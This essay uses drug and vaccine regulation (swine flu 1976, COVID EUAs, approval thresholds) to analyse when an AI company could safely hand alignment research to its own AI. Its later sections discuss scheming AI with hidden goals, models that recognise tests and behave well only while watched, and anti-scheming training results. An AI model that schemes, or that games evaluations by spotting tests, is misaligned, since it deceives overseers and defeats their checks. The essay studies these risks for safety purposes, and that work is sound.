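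In March, David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating almost the whole population before winter. Manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine in eggs, so the government had to order it in spring. One of the agency's advisers raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer rejected this because he thought influenza could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

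Sencer's memo called a widespread outbreak a strong possibility but gave no probability. Officials stated the forecast with more certainty as it moved up through the government. Within days the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that there would be a major epidemic in the autumn and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced the $135 million programme on 24 March.

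Over the summer the programme nearly stopped because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Then people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia began dying of pneumonia, and the first suspicion was swine flu. It was a different illness, now known as Legionnaires' disease. Congress knew this by the time it acted, but the scare helped persuade it to let the government take on the legal claims.

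Vaccination began on 1 October, and about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had the injection within ten weeks. In November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the swine flu epidemic it was meant to prevent never came. Lawrence Schonberger and other federal investigators later counted 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine. Some of the vaccinated people would have fallen ill anyway. The investigators put the excess at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinated adults, which suggests about 400 extra cases.

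Despite the outcome, officials may have been right to take the forecast seriously. Suppose the epidemic would have killed a million people, as Mathews feared, and the vaccine would have halved the death rate among the fifth of the population who had it. The programme would then have saved about 100,000 lives. Even if such an epidemic had only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the programme would have saved an expected 1,000 lives, against about 400 cases of an illness that most patients survive. But a million deaths was an alarming guess. With a tenth of that toll and the same chance, the expected number of lives saved would have been only 100, and the comparison would have been much closer.

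Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next health secretary, made a better criticism, which was that officials had decided more than they needed to, too early. The government had to order the vaccine in March, but it could have decided later whether to inject people. By October, months of surveillance, including a winter in the southern hemisphere, had found no further outbreak. Officials had not agreed in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Sencer's worry about speed was still partly justified, since the clinics took ten weeks to reach a fifth of the country.

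A developer could separate the same two decisions by building its tests, training its systems and working out the details of a handover, then waiting for evidence of an emergency before carrying it out. This works only if the evidence would arrive in time. An AI that had to finish a year's research before a rival's next model might need to start based on a forecast, much as Sencer thought the vaccinators did.

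### Who could declare an AI emergency

Section 564 covers threats from disease, weapons and similar agents, and no comparable procedure exists for handing alignment research over to AI. In practice the company would itself determine that there was an emergency, propose its own AI as the answer and approve the proposal. Even the anthrax authorization, for which one department both assessed the danger and was the customer for the vaccine, needed the agreement of two other authorities.

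The law lets health officials act on a "significant potential" for an emergency, so being a forecast does not disqualify the AI emergency. But influenza forecasters had several past pandemics to learn from and a virus to examine in the laboratory. A company can watch a rival's models, hiring and purchases of computer chips for some evidence of when the rival might build a dangerous system, but these are much weaker evidence of whether that system would cause a catastrophe.

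A company could avoid some of the mistakes of 1976 by writing down in advance which observations would lower its estimate of the danger. For example, if the rival's next model came late or did worse than expected, the company would have to reconsider its claim that time was short. It could also set a date on which its finding lapsed unless someone renewed it, since otherwise the finding could last as long as any careless rival existed. The one-year limit that Congress removed in 2013 would be far too long for a company whose lead is between one and twelve months, so a few weeks might be more suitable.

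An outside body would be a better judge than the company because it has less to gain from a handover. But it would need to see confidential information about several developers, understand the evidence and work quickly. A government might still be partial, for instance if it wanted its own country's companies to win. The company could prepare by showing its evidence to reviewers early, as drug sponsors do with the FDA.

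### An emergency that developers help to create

The race between AI developers is a large part of the danger that they cite, whereas vaccine makers do not normally spread the disease they offer to prevent. A leading company that releases stronger models gives its rivals a target to match and attracts investment to the field. If its security is poor, rivals may also obtain its models or methods.

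The danger is still real. If a careless rival is a month from losing control of its AI, how it got there doesn't matter for that month. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a company that contributes to an emergency can contribute less. Similarly, under American criminal law, people who recklessly create a danger often cannot use it to excuse what they do next.

Suppose a share c of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and that this part stops when the leader stops. A pause then costs the leader:

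lead lost = length of pause × (1 − c)

If c is zero, a five-month pause shortens the lead by five months. If c is 80 per cent, it shortens the lead by one month. The formula is rough, since a rival may have a backlog of ideas left to copy, but it shows why a company should find out how its rivals make progress before it concludes that a pause would lose too much of its lead. The planners of a deliberate handover consider a case in which American companies coordinate and Chinese developers advance mainly through leaked models and methods. Slowing down early would then lose the American companies almost none of their lead. Better security could also reduce the danger by making leaks less useful to rivals.

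### Slowing down as an alternative

If a regulator applied the FDA's test literally, early deference would pass easily, because no alternative way of doing alignment research at great speed has anything like regulatory approval. But considering only approved products makes sense in medicine only because other officials are responsible for measures such as closing schools. A company deciding whether to defer to AI has to consider all its options, including those that are not technologies.

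The most obvious alternative is to slow down. Advocates of early deference reply that one developer cannot slow its rivals. If the leader pauses for six months and a rival three months behind does not, the rival takes the lead and the world faces the same danger from a less careful company. In the FDA's terms, a pause by one company may not be an adequate alternative. A pause by all of them would be, but it may not be available.

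This is a serious reply, and it is strongest when several rivals make progress independently and cannot trust one another. But each rival could give the same reply. If three companies all refuse to pause because the other two will not, each may be describing its situation correctly even though the three together could stop. A developer that keeps racing also makes a joint pause harder to reach, whereas a drug company cannot make an approved medicine unavailable by developing a new one.

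Whether an alternative is available therefore depends partly on who is looking for it. The FDA can compare the supply of a drug with the needs of the whole country. If one hospital had run out and others had plenty, the sensible remedy would be to move some of the stock. Similarly, a government can restrict all the companies under its jurisdiction and negotiate with other governments, which no company can do. The planners assume that the government does not intervene enough to change the basic situation, so their argument shows at most that deference may be a company's best option after governments have failed to act. They also want AI systems to help make intervention easier before any handover, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement and demonstrating the risks to officials.

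The planners think a company could credibly signal its concern to governments by letting its rivals overtake it and giving them its safety methods, because doing so would be a sacrifice. They worry that the new leaders might apply the methods badly or not at all. They admit that this worry could be self-serving, since it gives a company a reason to stay ahead, and they expect chief executives to reject the idea anyway.

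Humans probably can't check all of the research quickly enough, but they might be able to check part of it. When the FDA authorized Tamiflu for babies in 2009, adults didn't need an authorization because the drug was already approved for them. A company could similarly keep human checks on research that people can assess in time and consider deferring to AI only on the rest. If the unchecked part included the design of successor systems, this would limit the risk less than it appears to, because a scheming AI would need only that part.

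### Handing over without deciding to

An EUA has a date, a named official and a published explanation, all of which deference to AI may lack. The planners expect that companies will probably train stronger models and give them more work until people are too slow to follow what is happening, rather than hand over deliberately.

Drift of this kind could have the disadvantages of both policies. The company would have trained a stronger, and so probably riskier, AI than it needed for the research. It would not have used its lead to make that AI trustworthy, because it had never planned to trust the AI. Since nobody had made a decision, nobody would have had to show that there was an emergency or that the alternatives were inadequate. The planners accept that responsibility may pass to AI gradually, but they think a planned handover at a definite point would be safer.

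They want companies to measure when their systems reach the relevant levels of ability and to make an explicit decision at that point. But measuring ability alone would not show how much a company already relied on its AI. To track that reliance, the company could measure the share of research results that a person had understood well enough to reject, and require a formal decision when the share fell below a fixed level. Reviewers under pressure might still claim to understand more than they did, so the company could plant errors in some results and count how many the reviewers caught.

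The requirement would be useful even to people who oppose early deference. If a company has to declare that it is about to rely on unchecked research, its staff, its board or a government has a chance to object.

### Decisions without published criteria

The closest thing to an emergency power over AI in the United States so far has been less orderly than section 564. In 2026 a White House executive order set up a nominally voluntary evaluation process for the most capable models. When Anthropic then widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for weeks and came back with new restrictions that send more requests to weaker models.

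In a commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato reports that the claim that users could get around Fable's safeguards came from another private company, that the government relied on verbal evidence, and that Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but considers it better than this process because the FDA is an established body that gives technical reasons and answers to Congress.

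Cato is a committed opponent of such regulation, and the government may have had reasons that it could not publish without helping attackers. The comparison with the FDA also makes the emergency route look a little better than it is, because Section 564 gives officials wide discretion and a sponsor has little hope of overturning a refusal in court. But the sponsor can read the four criteria beforehand, and the public can read the FDA's reasons when it authorizes a product. Anthropic could not have prepared a case to meet unpublished criteria, and outsiders could not tell whether the controls ended because the danger had passed or because the two sides had made a deal.

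The dispute was about which customers could use a model. But a company can defer to an AI it never releases on internal research, and a government that examines models only when they go on sale could miss that it had done so.

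## Deciding how much evidence is enough

In an emergency with no adequate alternative, using an unproven product makes sense only if it is likely enough to help. In 2020 the FDA asked COVID-19 vaccine makers for far more evidence of benefit than the law requires for an emergency use authorization (EUA), because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccines.

### The legal minimum

To win full approval for a drug, a sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning evidence from well-controlled studies. The FDA applies the same standard to vaccines, although they come under a separate law (Coughlin 2022, *FDA's Accelerated Approval, Emergency Use Authorization, and Pre-Approval Access*). The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials, but it sometimes accepts one trial with supporting evidence. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one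 trial by luck, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

For an EUA, the FDA only has to find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". The law sets no minimum probability. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA says it decides case by case from all the available evidence, which may include foreign trials, animal studies and laboratory experiments. In March 2020, for example, it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, based mainly on laboratory results and reports on small groups of patients. It revoked the authorization that June.

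*Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, counts more than 400 such authorizations for COVID-19 products in about thirteen months. The products ranged from ventilators to antibody tests, and some turned out to be unsafe or ineffective. The FDA had to weigh the risk of refusing a product that worked against the risk of authorizing one that didn't, and in many cases it chose to authorize.

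The FDA must also conclude that a product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Including potential benefits helps a product with little evidence behind it, because the FDA can give some weight to benefits that are plausible but unproven. But potential risks count too, so a sponsor can't assume that a side effect is absent just because nobody has looked for it. The law gives no formula for the comparison, and the answer depends on the disease. A drug that seriously harms one patient in a hundred might pass the test for Ebola and fail it for influenza in healthy adults.

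### The standard for COVID-19 vaccines

In June 2020 the FDA published the standard of efficacy that it expected for a vaccine licence, and in October it applied the same standard to EUAs. Fink (2020), in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, explained it to the agency's outside advisers. A vaccine had to show at least 50 per cent efficacy against a placebo, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents:

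efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease with the vaccine ÷ rate with the placebo)

The confidence interval is the range of efficacies that fit the results reasonably well. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with 10 cases among the vaccinated and 20 among the unvaccinated. The vaccine appears to be 50 per cent effective, but with so few cases it might do nothing. The trial would need roughly 150 cases in total, split the same way, to bring the lower end of the interval above 30 per cent.

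Fink argued that a weakly effective vaccine could do more harm than good. People who felt protected might drop other precautions, and the vaccine could make it harder to test better vaccines. Developers of later vaccines might also have to show only that theirs were nearly as good as the first. If each could be slightly worse than the one before, efficacy would decline step by step, a problem known as bio-creep. The number of vaccines in development was another reason to be strict. If 20 useless vaccines each had a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed.

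The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants in the main trial to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Krause and Gruber, both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explained why in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). Reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would leave time for them to appear and for doctors to assess them. The second month might also show whether protection was starting to fade. For a licence, the FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing. Krause and Gruber accepted that the new technology in some of the vaccines was a reason to wait longer, but thought two months was enough given the pandemic, the long experience with side effects of other vaccines and the high efficacy the agency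 would require.

Another danger is that a vaccine can make a later infection worse, as one against a common childhood lung virus did in the 1960s. If a COVID-19 vaccine did this, severe cases would be unusually common among the vaccinated. The FDA said in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) that five or more severe cases in the placebo group would generally be enough to check for this.

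| | Full approval | Legal minimum for an EUA | 2020 guidance for a COVID-19 vaccine EUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Substantial evidence | Reasonable to believe that it may be effective | At least 50% efficacy, with a lower bound above 30% |
| Usual evidence | Well-controlled trials | Whatever is available | At least one large, well-designed trial |
| Safety follow-up | Generally at least six months for a vaccine | No fixed period | A median of two months after the last dose |

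Heidt reports in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that experts disagreed about whether the 50 per cent standard was too low or too high. The two-month rule also caused a political dispute. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the rule made an authorization before the November presidential election unlikely, and President Donald Trump accused the FDA of a political attack on him.

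### The Pfizer trial

Pfizer and BioNTech's trial randomly assigned about 43,500 people to two doses of either the vaccine or a placebo. FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, counting from a week after the second dose. Efficacy was 95 per cent, and the lower end of the interval was about 90 per cent, three times the required minimum. If the vaccine had been only 50 per cent effective, about 57 of the 170 cases would have been in the vaccine group. Nine of the ten severe cases after the first dose were in the placebo group. Regulatory Focus' *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA's VRBPAC* (2020) gives a similar efficacy for Moderna's vaccine.

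The safety results were good but could not rule out rare harms. The trial followed about 19,000 vaccinated people for a median of two months. By a standard rule of thumb (3 ÷ 19,000), a reaction that none of them had could still affect as many as about 1 in 6,000 people. The trial would probably have missed a harm as rare as the extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccine. But COVID-19 had already killed more than 260,000 Americans, so the harm from a side effect that rare would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefit.

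On 10 December the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Some who voted against were concerned that the trial had included so few 16- and 17-year-olds. The longer-term results supported the majority on efficacy, which *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* reported as 91.3 per cent.

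The FDA later removed the 50 per cent minimum and instead asked sponsors to justify their efficacy figures, according to a notice added to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

### The costs of the two errors

A regulator can mistakenly approve a product that does net harm (a false approval) or refuse or delay one that does net good (a false refusal). How much evidence the regulator needs depends on how bad each mistake would be.

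Let p be the probability that the product does net good, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false refusal. Approving the product carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and refusing it carries an expected cost of p × R. Approval is therefore better when:

p > A ÷ (A + R)

Suppose 10,000 people have a deadly cancer. A drug that works would save 500 of them, while one that doesn't would kill 100 through its side effects. The regulator should approve the drug if the chance that it works is above 100 ÷ 600, or about 17 per cent, even if it probably doesn't work. If the disease were milder and a working drug would save only 20 people, the threshold would be 100 ÷ 120, or about 83 per cent.

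To compare a drug with this threshold, the regulator needs a prior, an estimate of p before the trial. Past success rates can provide a rough one. Coughlin reports that 3.4 per cent of cancer treatments that entered human trials were approved, compared with 33.4 per cent of vaccines before the pandemic.

Of 1,000 cancer drugs like the one in the example, 34 work. A trial that passes 90 per cent of working drugs and 2.5 per cent of useless ones will pass about 31 working drugs and 24 useless ones. A drug that passes therefore has about a 56 per cent chance of working, which is enough to approve it for the deadly cancer but not for the milder disease. If the prior were 33.4 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent, the same result would raise the chance to about 95 per cent, which is enough for both.

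The formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator can also ask for another trial. Another trial is worthwhile if it could change the decision and patients would not lose too much while waiting. For a drug just above the threshold, more testing often makes sense if the disease progresses slowly, but not if most patients would die before the results came in.

### What stricter rules cost after 1962

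In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 42 per year before the law to about 16 per year after it. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed almost all of the decline to the law.

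He then used sales of earlier drugs to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He accepted that the law had reduced spending on ineffective medicines, but thought this benefit was much smaller than the loss. He concluded that the overall effect on patients was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending.

Critics doubted both parts of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. This suggests American regulation had a large effect but explained only part of the decline. Defenders of the law added that most of the missing drugs were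 minor variations on existing ones, and that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

Sales are also a poor measure of a drug's value if doctors can't tell whether it works. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years. Peltzman's method relied on doctors gradually learning which drugs were worth buying, and the review suggests they often learned slowly or not at all.

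The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to count the losses from delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared American and British approvals in the 1970s, estimated that practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Britain had approved it, but by the mid-1970s doctors there had found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Related drugs later proved to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that Americans were losing something by waiting, but practolol itself would have harmed many of them.

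### Error rates for deadly and mild diseases

By convention, the FDA allows a useless drug about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo questioned this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They looked for the error rate and trial size that would minimise the expected harm to patients in the trial and those who would take the drug later. Making a trial easier to pass lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. They used US data on death and disability to estimate the harm from leaving each disease untreated, and assumed that a drug entering a trial had a 50 per cent chance of working.

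The best error rate was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, which many patients live with for years. By this measure, the FDA was too strict about the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about some milder ones.

In 2020 Lo, Shomesh Chaudhuri, Danying Xiao and Qingyang Xu extended the method to epidemics. When a disease spreads quickly, more people die during each month of testing, so the best trial is smaller and easier to pass. Their figures for COVID-19 were higher for vaccines than for drugs and varied a good deal with assumptions about how the virus would spread.

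| Product | Best chance of approving a useless product |
|---|---|
| Conventional standard, for comparison | 2.5% |
| Drug for prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| Drug for pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| COVID-19 drug, if each patient infects two others | 7.1% |
| COVID-19 vaccine, if each patient infects two others | 13.6% |
| COVID-19 drug, if infections per patient fall from 3 to 1.5 | 14.4% |
| COVID-19 vaccine, if infections per patient fall from 3 to 1.5 | 26.4% |

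These figures depend heavily on the prior probability that a drug works. If a trial passes 95 per cent of working drugs and 27.9 per cent of ineffective ones, a prior of 50 per cent means that about 77 per cent of the drugs that pass will work. With a prior of 3.4 per cent, only about 11 per cent will. The prior might also fall once the standard was relaxed, because companies would have more reason to submit drugs they doubted.

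The FDA, by contrast, required strong results for COVID-19 vaccines. The model leaves out some of the FDA's reasons, such as bio-creep and the effect of a bad vaccine on trust in other vaccines. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines would have passed under either standard, so for them the main drawback of the stricter one was delay. The harm from that delay is hard to estimate because manufacturers could supply only a small part of the population in the first weeks.

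### Who gets the blame

Economists have long argued that regulators are too cautious because people blame them more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one. People injured by an approved drug can often name it, while those who die for lack of a drug still in testing usually never hear of it. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up thalidomide. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and, as far as he could find, none about a failure to approve a drug.

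Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of synthetic human insulin in 1982, later said that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor hesitated because such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. Officials do have this incentive to delay, but it doesn't show that the FDA is too strict overall. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that its standard was too lenient for some diseases.

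The incentive also weakens or reverses when the victims of delay are visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments, and within days the agency announced quicker procedures for life-threatening diseases. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more media coverage. During the pandemic, newspapers printed the death toll every day, and Parasidis and colleagues describe EUAs that the FDA issued shortly after the White House publicly pressured it to move faster.

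The incentives around early deference are different again. After a takeover by a scheming AI, there might be nobody left to blame the company, so fear of blame would do little to prevent the worst outcome. The company would notice the harm from holding back much sooner, as its research slowed and its lead shrank. On the other hand, a deliberate handover sounds frightening, and a company might fear being blamed for a smaller accident along the way. It is therefore unclear which way a company would be biased, and advocates can't simply borrow the economists' claim that whoever decides will be too cautious.

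### How strict standards produce evidence and trust

One argument for strict standards is that they help create the evidence regulators use. Large trials are expensive, and a company has less reason to run one if it can sell its product without it. Patients also have less reason to join a trial, where they might get a placebo, if they can get the product from a doctor. A premature approval can therefore prevent people from finding out that it was a mistake. In June 2020 the FDA warned that authorizing a vaccine before large trials had finished could make it harder to show whether the vaccine worked.

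Strict standards also help people trust a product, and a vaccine does little good if people refuse it. Krause and Gruber feared that a shorter follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization. In August 2020 the FDA authorized convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who had recovered from COVID-19, without a completed placebo-controlled trial showing a benefit. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the results by saying the treatment would save 35 of every 100 patients, and he apologized the next day. In September only half of Americans polled by Gallup said they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. A later survey found 58 per cent, though many things besides the FDA's new guidance could explain the rise.

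Public trust can matter more than a fast approval. The United States has about 250 million adults, so if a rushed decision made 5 per cent of them refuse a vaccine, 12.5 million more people would remain unprotected. This loss of trust raises A in the formula, because a false approval also reduces the benefit from good products. A rushed approval can be less useful even when it is correct, if people don't believe in it. But trust doesn't justify unlimited delay, since people may also lose confidence in an agency that holds back a treatment they can see working elsewhere.

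A strict standard for deference could encourage the same kind of investment. If a company knows it can't defer to an AI until it has good evidence of the AI's honesty, it has more reason to pay for research into better tests. This works only if researchers can develop such tests in the time available. If no result could meet the standard, the company would have no reason to fund the research, and under pressure from rivals it might abandon the standard.

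### The threshold for deferring to an AI

The formula applies to any choice between acting and holding back under uncertainty, including whether to defer to an AI. Let p now be the probability that the AI is trustworthy and w the risk of waiting. A scheming AI causes a catastrophe with probability s if the company defers to it. For simplicity, suppose that a trustworthy AI would remove the outside danger and that all the catastrophes are equally bad. Deferring is then better when (1 − p) × s is less than w, which means:

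p > 1 − (w ÷ s)

This is the drug formula with A equal to s − w and R equal to w. If a scheming AI would certainly cause a catastrophe, the threshold is 98 per cent when the risk of waiting is 2 per cent, and 80 per cent when that risk is 20 per cent. If the risk of waiting were 60 per cent, the threshold would be only 40 per cent, and the company should defer to an AI that was probably scheming, as some advocates would.

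The risk of waiting, w, has to cover the whole period the company would otherwise hold back. If the outside danger is 1 per cent a month and the company would wait for a year, w is about 11 per cent and the threshold is about 89 per cent. The monthly figure would be right only if waiting one more month would end the outside danger.

Much of the disagreement about early deference is about w. Someone who thinks a careless rival will probably soon cause a catastrophe will see the world as a patient with pancreatic cancer, who should accept a treatment with a high chance of failure. Someone who thinks the outside danger is small will see it as a healthy person considering a vaccine. The FDA's approach in 2020 favours demanding strong evidence in the second case, but it can't be used to determine which case applies.

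### Starting without a track record

The company also needs a prior probability that its AI is honest, and it has nothing like the record of past drug approvals to base one on. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent. A company that starts at 90 per cent needs no further evidence. One that starts at 50 per cent needs test results that are at least four times as likely from a trustworthy AI as from a scheming one, and one that starts at 10 per cent needs results that are at least 36 times as likely. Such results may be hard to get, because a scheming AI would try to pass the same tests. Two careful companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from identical results solely because their priors differ.

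Testing many systems adds the problem that Fink described with vaccines. If a company trains one AI after another until one passes, outsiders could not judge how strong the evidence from that pass is without knowing how many systems had failed.

### When a false approval can't be undone

Medicine usually keeps the cost of a false approval within limits. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but a handover to a scheming AI may be impossible to reverse. The threshold rises towards certainty as the cost of a false approval grows relative to the cost of a false refusal:

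| Cost of false approval compared with false refusal | Probability of net good needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 17% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

Thresholds like these would apply to early deference if its purpose were to bring forward cures for disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that deferring a year earlier to a trustworthy AI would prevent all of those deaths, while deferring to a scheming one would kill all 8 billion people. The threshold is then 8,000 ÷ 8,060, or about 99.3 per cent. It would be higher if the company also counted the future generations who would never live.

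If a false approval were infinitely harmful, only certainty would justify deferring, so the company could never defer. But by the same reasoning, it could never wait if a rival might cause an equally permanent catastrophe. When both mistakes could be unrecoverable, treating the harms as infinite doesn't settle the choice, and the company has to compare the two probabilities. The threshold is then 1 − (w ÷ s) again, which can be well below 99 per cent. The possibility of unrecoverable harm therefore rules out deferring early for modest benefits, but not deferring early to avoid a large risk of equal harm.

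Very high thresholds are also hard to meet because the company's own reasoning may be wrong. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point about the safety of particle colliders. If an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the argument is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may determine how safe the experiment really is. A company might calculate that its AI is 99.9 per cent likely to be trustworthy. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and in that case the AI is as likely as not to be scheming, the probability that it is trustworthy falls to about 97.4 per cent. That is enough if the risk of waiting is 20 per cent, but not if it is 2 per cent.

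## What a vaccine trial and a test of an AI can each show

A vaccine trial can show fairly precisely how often a vaccine causes harm. A company testing an AI for hidden goals can run many more tests than a trial has patients and still learn much less, because its tests lack most of the conditions that make trials informative.

### What a clinical trial relies on

A vaccine trial has many participants, and each one adds new information because one person's allergic reaction does not affect whether another person has one.

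Researchers also assign people to the vaccine or the placebo at random. In any group of 43,000 adults, some will fall ill within two months with or without the vaccine. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference between them almost certainly comes from the vaccine. In the Pfizer trial, four vaccinated people and nobody in the placebo group developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial weakness. If the vaccine had no effect on the condition, all four cases would still fall in the vaccine group one time in 16, so luck could explain the difference. The FDA also noted that four cases was consistent with how often people get the condition anyway.

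Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have studied this risk for decades. They can measure it and know how it tends to develop in patients.

A vaccine also acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. Trials usually keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the placebo, but only because knowing could change how they behave.

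### The rule of three

With enough participants, researchers can draw conclusions even about a harm that never appeared. If a vaccine harms a share p of people, the chance that a trial with n vaccinated people sees no case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which also gave the figure of 1 in 6,000 for the 19,000 people in the Pfizer trial's two-month safety data. For all of the roughly 21,700 people who received the vaccine, it gives about 1 in 7,200, with 95 per cent confidence. A reaction that affects 1 in 20,000 people would still have had a 34 per cent chance of not appearing in the trial.

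The rule has limits even in medicine. It covers only harms that appear while researchers are following the participants, and its bound applies to the average rate across everyone in the trial. If 2,000 of the vaccinated participants were young men and a harm affected only them, the trial could rule out only rates above about 1 in 670 in that group. A trial also provides little evidence about people unlike its participants, such as pregnant women, whom the Pfizer trial excluded.

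### Why the rule fails for hidden goals

The rule works for many ordinary faults in AI. If an AI completes 1,000 tasks without misreading a date, and the tasks are a random sample of the work it will do later, it probably misreads dates in fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000. Each task is a new chance to make the mistake, and the AI has no reason to avoid it only during the test.

A model with a hidden goal has that goal in every test. If it behaves well in one test because it recognised that it was being tested, it will probably behave well in the next 999 for the same reason. The thousand results are then closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones. A vaccine trial would have the same problem if researchers vaccinated one person and took that person's temperature a thousand times.

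Separately trained models would provide more independent evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a training method produces schemers less than 1 per cent of the time, a company would need about 300 models trained that way, none of them schemers. It could hardly afford to train its best model 300 times. It would also need a reliable way to check each one for scheming, which it lacks.

Even a valid limit on the rate of bad behaviour might be too high. A vaccine that harms 1 person in 7,200 may still protect most of the others, but an AI that sabotaged 1 task in 7,200 would sabotage about 140 in a million. Even one sabotaged task could do serious harm if the task was designing the AI's successor.

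### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 10 per cent chance of scheming, and that a schemer would pass the company's tests 80 per cent of the time. Assume for simplicity that an honest AI always passes. Of 1,000 such AIs, 100 would be schemers, and 80 of those would pass along with all 900 honest ones. An AI that passes still has an 80 in 980 chance of scheming, or about 8 per cent, so passing reduces the estimated risk by less than a fifth.

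More tests help only if they can catch schemers that the earlier ones missed. If each schemer had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests, only about 11 of the 100 schemers would pass all ten, and the risk would fall to about 1.2 per cent. But if the same 80 schemers passed every test because they recognised that kind of test, the risk would stay at 8 per cent. A company would therefore learn more from a new kind of test, such as examining the model's internal workings, than from a hundred more of the old kind.

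The company can also work out how good its tests need to be. Starting from the same 10 per cent, it could become 95 per cent confident that the AI was honest only if schemers passed at most 47 per cent of the time. That limit falls to 18 per cent for 98 per cent confidence, and to 9 per cent for 99 per cent confidence.

A failed test would be stronger evidence, though not proof. If honest AIs failed 5 per cent of the time for innocent reasons, 45 honest AIs and 20 schemers of the original 1,000 would fail. An AI that failed would then have about a 31 per cent chance of being a schemer. A company that wanted to go ahead could look for an innocent explanation, and it would be right more often than not. It should therefore decide before testing what it will do if the AI fails.

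The 80 per cent figure is a guess, because nobody has a sample of real schemers to test. Researchers have instead measured how well models recognise tests and how often auditors find hidden goals that someone has planted.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI to train its models o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers taught the models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and counted covert acts, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

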